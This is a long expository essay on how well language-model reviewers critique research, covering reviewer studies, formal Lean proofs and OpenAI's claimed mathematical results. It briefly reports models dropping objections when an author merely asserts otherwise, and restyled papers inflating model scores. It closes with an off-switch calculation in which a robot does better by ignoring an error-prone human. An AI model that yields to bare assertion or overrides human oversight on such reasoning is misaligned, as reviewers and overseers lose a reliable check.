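*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared whole reviews instead of separate objections. It measured their similarity using embeddings, which represent texts with similar meaning and wording as similar lists of numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 when written by humans and 0.882 when written by GPT and Claude models.

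The models also wrote similar reviews of different papers, partly because they reuse stock questions. Average similarity across papers was 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in even 1% of the human reviews. An author can safely give little weight to a question that would fit almost any paper.

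Embeddings mix wording with content, so they measure shared objections poorly. Gusev calculated both embedding similarity and overlap for ICLR and found that similarity barely changed between 2026 and 2027, when overlap rose most. Still, standard summaries and praise can't explain all of the difference between models and people, because it was larger when Baumann and colleagues used only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

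The models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with the human scores. The low correlation with human scores is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because human reviewers also disagree with each other. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that one human reviewer's rating of an ICLR 2027 paper has a correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two. The models might agree with each other so much more because they both recognise some quality that people overlook, or because they both respond to something irrelevant.

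There is some evidence for the second explanation. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite the 60 papers without doing any new research, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. Scores from model reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, with increases from both GPT and Claude. The papers may have deserved some of that increase for clearer writing, but the changes were mostly stylistic, and some of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the results did not support. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' biases differ and partly cancel out, whereas a trick that fools one model is likely to fool others.

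They also report that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than the scores in model-written reviews. When an accepted paper and a rejected one were compared at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average model score 71% of the time. However, only about a fifth of the reviews were model-written, so a typical paper had several human scores but only one from a model. Averaging alone would give the human scores an advantage.

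### How objections change with the model version

The objections an author receives depend on which model, and which version of it, reviews the paper. Guo had 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review the same 24 papers and sorted their objections by type. Claude Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, but later Claude models did so in 46–83%. Google's Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33–62% of reviews, GPT models did so in 8–29%, and Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 never did. GPT models said that claims went beyond the evidence in 50–79% of reviews, compared with 17–33% for Gemini models.

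These differences are a reason to use more than one family of models for a structural review. But a model that reports more mathematical errors may be finding more real ones or raising more false alarms, and the study did not establish which.

Verdicts changed even more. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions, Opus 4.6 gave 62% a favourable rating and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave 10%. No paper moved in the other direction. To see whether the critiques themselves had changed, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from reviews of 79 papers and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate each paper from the critique alone. It rated 35–38% of the papers favourably based on Opus 4.6's critiques, but only 1% based on Opus 5.5's.

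A 24-point difference remained after the critiques were rewritten to remove judgemental wording but keep all the technical content, so the newer version, Opus 5.5, was not just using harsher language. Its rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Sol judged that the paper's text supported 83% of the newer version's objections and 87% of the older one's. If those judgements are right, the newer version raised more than twice as many objections with only a small loss of accuracy.

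An author who submits the same theory to a newer model may therefore get a much worse verdict and a longer list of mostly legitimate complaints. Recording the model version used for each review lets the author tell whether a different verdict comes from the new model or from revisions to the theory.

The same objection can also lead to different verdicts. All four of Guo's main models pointed out the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of an award-winning ICML paper, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

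### Training reviewers on model-written reviews

ICLR publishes its reviews, so model-written reviews may end up in the training data of later models. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four copies of this reviewer further on reviews of 2024 papers, with 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the reviews written by the model itself.

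Each copy reviewed 2,000 other papers three times. As the share of training reviews written by a model rose from 0% to 100%, the average distance between the embeddings of reviews of the same paper fell by about 11%. The variety across different papers fell by about 5%, with most of the drop occurring as soon as the training data included any model-written reviews. Ratings also bunched together, with 3s falling from 20.1% to 11.2% of reviews and 6s rising from 33.4% to 40.0%.

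If the first round of training had included model-written reviews, a second round on them made the resulting reviews even less varied. But when the second round used only official reviews, copies produced about equally varied reviews of the same paper whether or not their first round had included model-written ones. This suggests that the loss of variety is reversible, at least after one round.

Ho and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it writes, to push the most affected copy towards the patterns of official reviews. Its reviews of different papers became slightly more varied, but its three reviews of the same paper became even more alike, which makes them less useful to an author who wants several different critiques.

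The experiment shows one way models' habits could converge, but not how strongly this affects commercial models, which train on far more than reviews. The experiment also relied on embeddings and did not test whether the copies missed more faults.

### Whether a varied panel finds more faults

An author can try to widen a panel's coverage by running the same critic again, changing its instructions or role, or adding models from other families. Running it again seems to help least with strong models. When Litvak reran the general-purpose models on the papers with 100 planted errors, the extra runs found nothing new, but Litvak didn't try settings that make the output more random. Repeated runs did help small models solve more mathematics problems.

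Giving models different roles produces more varied reviews. On a measure of review diversity, Goyal and colleagues scored their system of specialised agents at 0.31. Other systems built on general models scored at most 0.25, and human committees scored 0.43. Models trained specifically to write reviews scored only 0.01–0.02, so several runs of one such model may not provide a varied panel. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that instructing models to review as experts made their critiques more systematic, but they still differed from human critiques. Neither result shows that assigning roles helped models find faults they would otherwise have missed.

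Planted errors can show whether different models find the same problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted mathematical mistakes, false claims, faulty reasoning and errors of experimental design in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them when simply asked for a review, and 71.6% when a system called OpenAIReview had it go through each paper passage by passage, with a running summary of definitions and claims. Adding the errors that five other models found with the same system raised the total to 83.3%. The five models together added about as much as the change of procedure had for GPT-5.5 alone.

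The additional models also make more work for the author. On a separate set of conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 19 comments per paper and the six models together made about 77, including duplicates. OpenAIReview users complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

Litvak's results also support using a mixed panel. All the general-purpose models together found 91 of the errors, 20 more than the best one alone, and two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. One of those tools, Refine.ink, added the most to what the best model found, even though several of the general-purpose models found more errors than Refine.ink did. However, it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model.

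The models in these panels found different errors but also missed many of the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models, and all six missed the same 16.7% of the errors. If the models had missed errors independently, at their individual miss rates, this figure would have been about 0.7%. Shared blind spots may explain the excess, or some of the errors may be hard for any reviewer to find.

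The consequence for an author is much the same under either explanation. Adding another family of models is worthwhile if the author has time to check more objections, but its failure to report a particular kind of fault may add little evidence that the fault is absent. One easy test is to delete a necessary premise from a few sound arguments and give them to every critic on the panel. If none of the critics reports the gap, the author has to look for missing premises some other way, however varied the critics' other objections are.

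## Model reviews beside human peer review

A human reader might notice a missing premise that every model on a panel overlooks. But people also miss faults and disagree about the ones they find, so a comparison with models has to start with how well human review works.

### How reliable human reviewers are

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees review about 10% of its submissions. As Kim and colleagues recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. The committees agreed more than they would have by chance, since NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions and two committees choosing at random would each have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices. The experiments don't show which committee was right, or whether either missed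 an error, because acceptance also depends on how interesting a paper seems.

Medical journals have directly measured how many errors reviewers miss. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test in 2008, in which 607 reviewers read three reports of medical trials with planted faults and found 27% of the faults, according to GeekWeek. The best model of 2026 found 96% of the faults in the same three reports.

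That comparison favors the models. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every fault, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. The computer scientist Nihar Shah, quoted in GeekWeek, calls the comparison a little unfair because a language model keeps looking. The models can also draw on guidelines for medical trials, some of which did not exist in 2008. Still, an author who wants a complete list of faults needs a reviewer who keeps looking.

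*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which human reviewers in machine learning did even worse. Only one of their 79 reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

Human reviewers also rarely make the same criticism. Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg examined reviews of 153 papers submitted to psychology journals and reported in 1990 that two reviews of the same paper typically had no criticism in common. This is partly to be expected when each reviewer finds only about a quarter of the faults, so the disagreement may reflect limited attention as much as different perspectives.

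### The study of 82 Nature-family papers

Kim and colleagues compared human and model reviews one criticism at a time. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, that had public copies of the first human reviews and of the manuscript those reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. The models could open the supplementary files and the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the original reviews.

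Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least somewhat significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
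|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer but scored higher on the combined measure, mainly because more of its correct criticisms were significant. Claude and Gemini also scored higher than the best human on that measure, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

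The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the models, but it may have helped them on this measure, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms is unlikely to use one on a typo. In total, however, the scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 times to GPT-5.2's. An author with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's shorter list, but one who wanted the most good objections would have done better with the best human reviewer.

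That advantage may not last if models are allowed to write longer lists. In a follow-up rated by a model, Kim and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five criticisms to fifteen. Its average list grew from 3.6 to 7.4 criticisms, and the share passing all three tests stayed at about 95%. The longer lists included 42% of the good human criticisms, up from 27%.

The scientists' ratings are also less certain for significance, the test where the models gained most. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time, but agreed on its significance, rated on a three-point scale, only 59.9% of the time. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from models. They judged GPT-5.2's whole review to be at least as good as the best human's 48.6% of the time.

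### Same places, different criticisms

The study's overlap figures, about 21% between models and 3% between people, need careful interpretation because they depend on the length of the reviews. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other, then calculated the share of pairs in which both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Two identical lists of five different criticisms would score only 20%, because five of their 25 pairs match, and two identical lists of nine would score 11%, with nine matches in 81 pairs.

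The models averaged 4.2 criticisms per review, so their 21% overlap is close to the maximum possible. Multiplying each overlap by the average number of criticisms per review gives about 0.9 matches for each model criticism and 0.3 for each human one. By this rough estimate, models repeated one another about three times as often as people did, while the raw percentages suggest six or seven times as often.

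A single model overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as a second human did, raising 27.1% of the reviewer's criticisms compared with 25.8%. Three models together criticised 83.0% of the places that the human reviewers had criticised but made only 46.3% of the same criticisms. Two reviewers may both object to a figure, for example, one because it lacks error bars and the other because its colours are hard to tell apart. In a theory, a model could object to a faulty lemma for the wrong reason, and an author who dismissed the objection without checking the lemma for other errors could miss the real fault.

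Of the models' criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct. The scientists rated these criticisms highly significant slightly less often than those that human reviewers had also made. GPT-5.4 did the matching for all these comparisons and was right on 92.7% of the 164 pairs that people had labelled.

### Mistakes the models kept making

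The scientists' comments described 16 recurring weaknesses in the model reviews. The most common, in 54 of 260 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, one GPT-5.2 review included the criticism that a particle physics paper contained too little information about its analysis for outsiders to reproduce it. A physicist replied that the collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such information internal and that nobody expects it in such a paper.

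Another 46 comments objected that a model's demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37 cases, a model reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the way a model summarises earlier material when it runs out of space, which loses details it needs later. Other comments complained that the three models repeated one another or wrote at length without specifying what the authors should change.

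A claim that a theory never states some assumption is easy to check by searching the text. A model's ignorance of a field's customs is harder to deal with, partly because the custom may be wrong. The model's complaint about the CERN paper was accurate, and someone outside particle physics might think the collaboration should publish more. An insider can tell the author that specialists will find an objection naive, but the objection may still be right.

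### King and Worthington's comparison

The human reviewers in most studies are unpaid and busy. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with stronger human ones. They run rapidPeer, a service at Harvard that pays experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. It asks reviewers to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

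The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, which is the fairer comparison with people, it had only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In the tuned condition, which is closer to what a journal would use, it had a prompt written for the model and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. Some of the papers may have been published before Claude's training ended, so King and Worthington tested whether this gave it an advantage.

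*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose Claude's reviews over human ones every time in a blind comparison. Three former journal editors, who did not know that a model had written any of the reviews, read ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred Claude's in 26 of 30 judgements. Claude's reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

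The 30 judgements cover only ten papers, so they provide less information than judgements of 30 different papers would. If one human review was poor, all three editors would probably notice. The result is still hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't show how often editors would prefer Claude's reviews in general, or whether they would prefer them for every kind of paper.

The political scientist Musgrave found the study interesting but thought its claims were far too strong for such a limited sample. He objected that the judges did not see the papers, so they could compare the form of the reviews but not the quality of their scholarship. He also objected that the study had no placebo test to separate form from substance. The judges marked the reviews against a rubric, whereas he thought a good human review concentrates on the few points that matter most.

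The objection about form is partly right. GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the reviews alone, and a reader who hasn't seen the paper can't tell a perceptive criticism from an invented one. But King and Worthington separately checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They also had the human reviews rewritten in the model's style, and Claude kept its advantage both in that comparison and in one limited to reviews of similar length. This is close to the test Musgrave says is missing, but it leaves open whether a judge would prefer a fluent model review full of bad criticisms to a plain human one with good ones.

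The objection to the rubric seems stronger. RapidPeer asks for thorough advice, and models are good at being thorough. If a human reviewer spends two pages on the one assumption that invalidates a theory, and a model mentions it in a sentence among thirty suggestions, a rubric with separate marks for sources, methods, framing and figures could favour the model. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved more after a model's review, which would have helped settle this.

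Musgrave also had the newer Claude Opus 5.5 review the study, and it made many of the same criticisms. He considers the result useful but no substitute for human judgement.

### Whether a judge from another company is independent

King and Worthington chose GPT-5.5 as the judge because it shares no lineage with Claude. This rules out the simplest form of self-preference. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes when they act as judges.

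In this study, GPT-5.5 would be an independent check if its mistakes in judging reviews were unrelated to Claude's mistakes in writing them. However, these mistakes may be related. If Claude misreads a theorem in a way that is common among language models, GPT-5.5 may find the resulting objection convincing. Both models may also have learned from human raters to associate long, orderly lists with quality. Rewriting the human reviews in Claude's style does not remove the models' shared preferences about what a review should cover.

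GPT-5.5 picked Claude's reviews every time, but this doesn't show that they were better, because a strong enough bias towards them would produce the same result. Researchers could test for this bias by inserting false criticisms into some of Claude's reviews and seeing whether GPT-5.5 then picked the human ones. The editors' verdicts are better evidence because they come from people with different training, though there were only three editors.

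Other studies with human judges also found that models write good reviews, so that conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's verdicts. Those verdicts are much weaker evidence of the size of the models' advantage.

### A conference and two medical journals

The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built on OpenAI's models reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review. This took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The model reviews were clearly labelled and gave no scores or recommendations.

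Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating each on nine qualities from −2 to 2. The model reviews did better than the human reviews on six of the nine, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They did worse on the other three because respondents thought they overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors and slightly more bad advice. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

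Replying was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from a model. Authors were also more enthusiastic than committee members, possibly because only the human reviewers could recommend rejection, which gave authors less cause to resent the model.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the model had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Most of its objections may have been too minor to affect a decision, or the members may have been reluctant to change their minds.

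Results from medical journals conflict. King and Worthington summarise a comparison of reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded that AI could screen for basic errors but lacked insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared human and model reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. They removed the headings and numbered lists typical of model writing, then had two editors rate the reviews on seven qualities without knowing who had written each one. The model reviews scored higher on most qualities, including precision and balance, but not on politeness.

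The models' recommendations matched the journal's decision for 27 of 40 papers, and the majority of human reviewers matched it for 23 of the 32 papers without a tied vote. The models did respectably, given that the editors had presumably read the human reviews before deciding. But a journal's decision is a poor measure of whether a paper is sound, and all the rejected papers have since been published.

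These results may be compatible. Human reviewers tend to raise different points, which gives them an advantage on variety, while a careful model does better when individual reviews are compared for precision or helpfulness. The studies also used different models and prompts, and detailed instructions can greatly increase the number of errors a model finds.

### The ICML 2026 trial

Many human reviewers now use language models themselves. Kim, Deng and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that compared two reviewing policies. The conservative policy banned language models, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to look for the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

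The organisers moved a random 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy to the conservative one. The choice of policy had almost no effect on acceptance rates, which were 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, or on average scores, which were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the committee members overseeing the reviews rated them slightly higher.

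The trial can't show whether models review as well as people, because neither policy allowed a model to do the reviewing. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way the policy forbade. A detector of model-written text classified only about half of the reviews under the ban as human-written.

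In a second part of the trial, the organisers randomly assigned a policy to reviewers and compared reviews of the same paper. The detector classified 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of 13 percentage points. If using a model to write a review raised its score by half a point, this difference would raise the average score by about 0.06 points, too little for the trial to rule out. The survey suggests a much larger difference in how many reviewers used a model for any purpose, so the trial is better evidence that help with reading and polishing has little effect on scores.

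The trial also did not test whether the permissive policy made reviewers find more errors or repeat one another more often. Overlap between reviews has risen at ICLR, possibly because reviewers use similar models. An editor who sends a paper to three people may therefore receive three reviews based on the same model's output. An author who wants a check independent of models has to ask the human reader not to use one.

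### What a peer supplies besides errors

The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj argues in Times Higher Education that a reviewer does more than detect errors. A peer knows the field's current disputes, can be questioned about a judgement, and may be persuaded by a good reply. A model has no stake in whether a theory is true and can't be embarrassed by its own mistakes.

Accountability gives reviewers a reason to be careful. When ICML caught reviewers who had used a model despite the ban, it rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. A model can't be penalized this way, so responsibility falls on whoever acts on its review. But accountability is limited in human peer review too, since most reviewers are anonymous and few face consequences for missing an error. Turner would let models help authors improve their papers but wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish.

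When a specialist withdraws an objection after reading the author's answer, that can be evidence that the answer is good, provided the specialist would have held firm against a bad one. Models also withdraw objections, but sometimes a flat assertion is enough to make them do it. King, however, told Times Higher Education that human reviewers, authors and editors try not to offend one another, and that using a model removes this kind of flattery. Both problems can occur, since a person may soften the first report to be polite, while a model may criticise freely at first and then give way when the author replies.

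Knowing a field's disputes is especially useful when reviewing theoretical proposals. A specialist may know that a harmless-looking assumption has divided the field for decades, or that someone tried the same argument years ago and gave it up. Such knowledge often circulates only in conversation, so a model can't have learned it from published text.

Specialists in a field may share a blind spot because they learned from the same textbooks and teachers and have careers invested in the same ideas. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that no deeper theory with hidden variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that it relied on an unjustified assumption about averages. Physicists mostly ignored her criticism and kept citing von Neumann's result until John Bell attacked the same assumption in 1966. Many leading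 physicists in 1950 would have endorsed the result, but their opinions would not have been independent. Reviewers can therefore make very different criticisms of a paper while all accepting the same doubtful premise.

Models learn from what these communities publish, so they may inherit the same fashions. King and Worthington warn that model reviews could push science towards conventional arguments, and Musgrave fears that journals will make the dominant views permanent by writing them into their official prompts. A field with thousands of human reviewers at least has some dissenters, as physics had Hermann, although an editor still has to choose one of them and take the criticism seriously. An author can also ask for a critique from someone in a rival school, who will be less inclined to accept premises that the author's colleagues take for granted.

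### How little of this concerns theory

Few of these comparisons examine theoretical work separately. Kim and colleagues used 82 papers from the physical, biological and health sciences. King and Worthington included formal mathematical models, but their main results combine these with statistical and qualitative studies. The trial excluded reviewers of ICML's position papers, who could not use models at all. Jayaram and colleagues asked authors of theoretical computer science papers for their opinions of Google's Paper Assistant Tool, but did not compare its reviews with human ones.

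The results may not carry over well to philosophical arguments. Of the 132 comments that praised the models in the Nature-family study, 73 concerned statistics and research methods or the inspection of source code, and a philosophical argument usually has neither data nor code. The models' most common weakness, ignorance of a field's norms, could also matter more for such an argument, because a reader has to know which assumptions the field already accepts. Models are better suited to reviewing mathematical proofs than philosophical arguments, and strong models find most planted mathematical errors.

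Human review of theory is an uncertain baseline too, as the philosophers' disagreements in the Counterexample Game showed. An author who sends a new definition to two philosophers should expect them to disagree, and will learn more from their reasons than their verdicts.

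## Checks that add evidence a model critique cannot

A second philosopher, like a second model, reads the same text as the first, so a sentence that misled one may mislead the other. Heawood instead challenged Kempe's proof by drawing a map on which the method failed. Anyone able to colour a map could confirm this without following Kempe's reasoning. A check that uses a new source of evidence is more independent because its mistakes tend to have different causes from those of earlier checks.

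*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which repeated reviews by OpenAI's tools missed an error in a proof written by an OpenAI model. Q. Tang was using GPT-6 Pro to prove a conjecture in representation theory, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed the draft. OSVerify, a reviewing system built on language models, then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and found no problem, but OSVerify found a second error, which invalidated the proof.

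A differently organised critic can still help. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. But if OSVerify finds nothing in the next version of a proof, the author is again relying on a model's failure to find a mistake.

### Proofs that a computer can check

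Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. An author or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and then the proof in Lean, usually with the help of Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved results. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects it unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

In the off-switch argument, a robot that is unsure of an action's value *u* waits for a human to decide. The argument relies on the average of max(*u*, 0) never being lower than the average of *u*. A Lean proof could show that max(*u*, 0) ≥ *u* for every *u*, then apply a result that averaging preserves such an inequality. To make this a theorem about robots, the author also has to define what the human does. The value of waiting equals the average of max(*u*, 0) only if the human stops every harmful action and allows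 every useful one, so the proof cannot be completed without that assumption.

Formal proof has a great advantage over model critics, which are worst at noticing missing text. If a formal proof lacks a premise it needs, it fails at the step that depends on that premise. For example, a formal version of Euclid's proof of his first proposition would fail where he takes for granted that the two circles cross.

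Confident wording and a famous author have no effect on a proof assistant's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a formal proof. The kernel could contain a bug, but such a bug would have little to do with what language models find persuasive.

Two shortcuts can make an unfinished proof look finished. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and an author can add a missing claim as an axiom. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), which formalises a simple quantum field theory, initially assumed three of the results it needed. This is a sensible way to work as long as readers know about it. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and an author should check that list before trusting a proof that a model has formalised.

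Many results still have no formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems without formalising them all. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally agree the papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong.

### Whether the formal statement says what the author meant

A formal proof in Lean establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement the author had in mind. Suppose an author claims that one particular question makes every language model lie. The code might instead contain the weaker claim that for every model there is some question that makes it lie, where the question can differ from model to model. Lean could accept a proof of the weaker claim while the author's claim remained unproved.

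A faulty definition can do more damage. If the conditions for being an "honest model" contradict one another, no model satisfies them, and Lean will accept both a proof that all honest models are safe and a proof that they are all dangerous.

In a workshop paper, *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) measured how often different methods catch such mismatches. They used 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, some of which differed in meaning in known ways. Checking only that the code was well formed caught 41.2% of the mismatches, and a model judge caught 63.3%. Their own method generates claims that should follow from the intended theorem or imply it, then uses Lean to test whether the same implications hold for the formal version. It caught 89.6% of the mismatches and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of the faithful statements.

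An author can do something similar by hand, by listing a few consequences the theorem should have and a few it should not. In Mohammad and Sheikh's system, a language model writes these test claims, so a misunderstanding that models share could survive the test. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out the further difficulty that a statement's meaning often depends on the surrounding text and on unwritten conventions.

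Separating this part of the check from the rest makes it easier. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers examined the definitions, assumptions and conclusion of each formal statement before relying on a proof of it. The project kept the final statements apart from the supporting proofs, so a reviewer did not have to reconstruct how a model had reached them. For noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

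### A correct formal proof of a badly argued theorem

Even when the formal statement is right, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The faulty proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is actually 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof that compiled, but it had used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, yet an author who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was valid too.

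Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in published work. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and released a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function by those of another, up to four orders higher. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

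This doesn't put the main theorem in doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But reviewers still need to check the paper itself. To find out whether its argument works, and not just whether its conclusion is true, they have to compare the formal proof with the written one step by step.

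### What each check contributed to the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Solving a Millennium Prize problem requires proving that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's proof covers only existence. According to the company's announcement, which the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language by September 9, 2026 and finished the Lean version on October 16.

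Compiling the Lean version, which has about a million lines, confirmed that the theorem in the code follows from its axioms. Five people could hardly have confirmed that by reading. Compiling could not show that this was the theorem physicists wanted, so that question went to a committee OpenAI had convened, made up of David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On November 10 they declared themselves satisfied that the code corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

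These two checks can fail for different reasons. A bug in Lean would not affect how the physicists read the theorem, and Lean could check the steps of the proof even if the physicists had no time to follow them. But neither check could replace the other. If the code had stated the wrong theorem, a correct proof of it would not have established the intended one.

Woit thinks it did state the wrong theorem, at least for the prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the result. Woit argues that OpenAI proved this excluded kind of existence. If he is right, the theorem stands but does not count as half of the prize problem. Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, sat on the committee. Witten called the proof a "very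 important milestone", though that remark does not answer Woit's point. More Lean code would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what "existence" has to mean.

Lean also did not check OpenAI's description of the work. The company announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particles. When the committee released the full written material in late November, Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory in question has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. He also described the committee's assessments of the results beyond pure Yang–Mills theory as highly incomplete. Claiming more than the argument supports is an ordinary structural fault, and here a reader had to find it by comparing the announcement with the mathematics.

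### Calculations and simulations

Most frameworks in philosophy and AI safety are too informal for Lean, but an author can often calculate part of one. Suppose an action in the off-switch argument is worth +10 with a probability of 90% and −10 with a probability of 10%. A robot that acts at once gets 8 on average. One that waits for a perfect human gets 9. If the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting yields

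0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.

So this robot does better by ignoring the human. A program that tried many error rates would show that waiting stops being worthwhile once the human errs more than 10% of the time.

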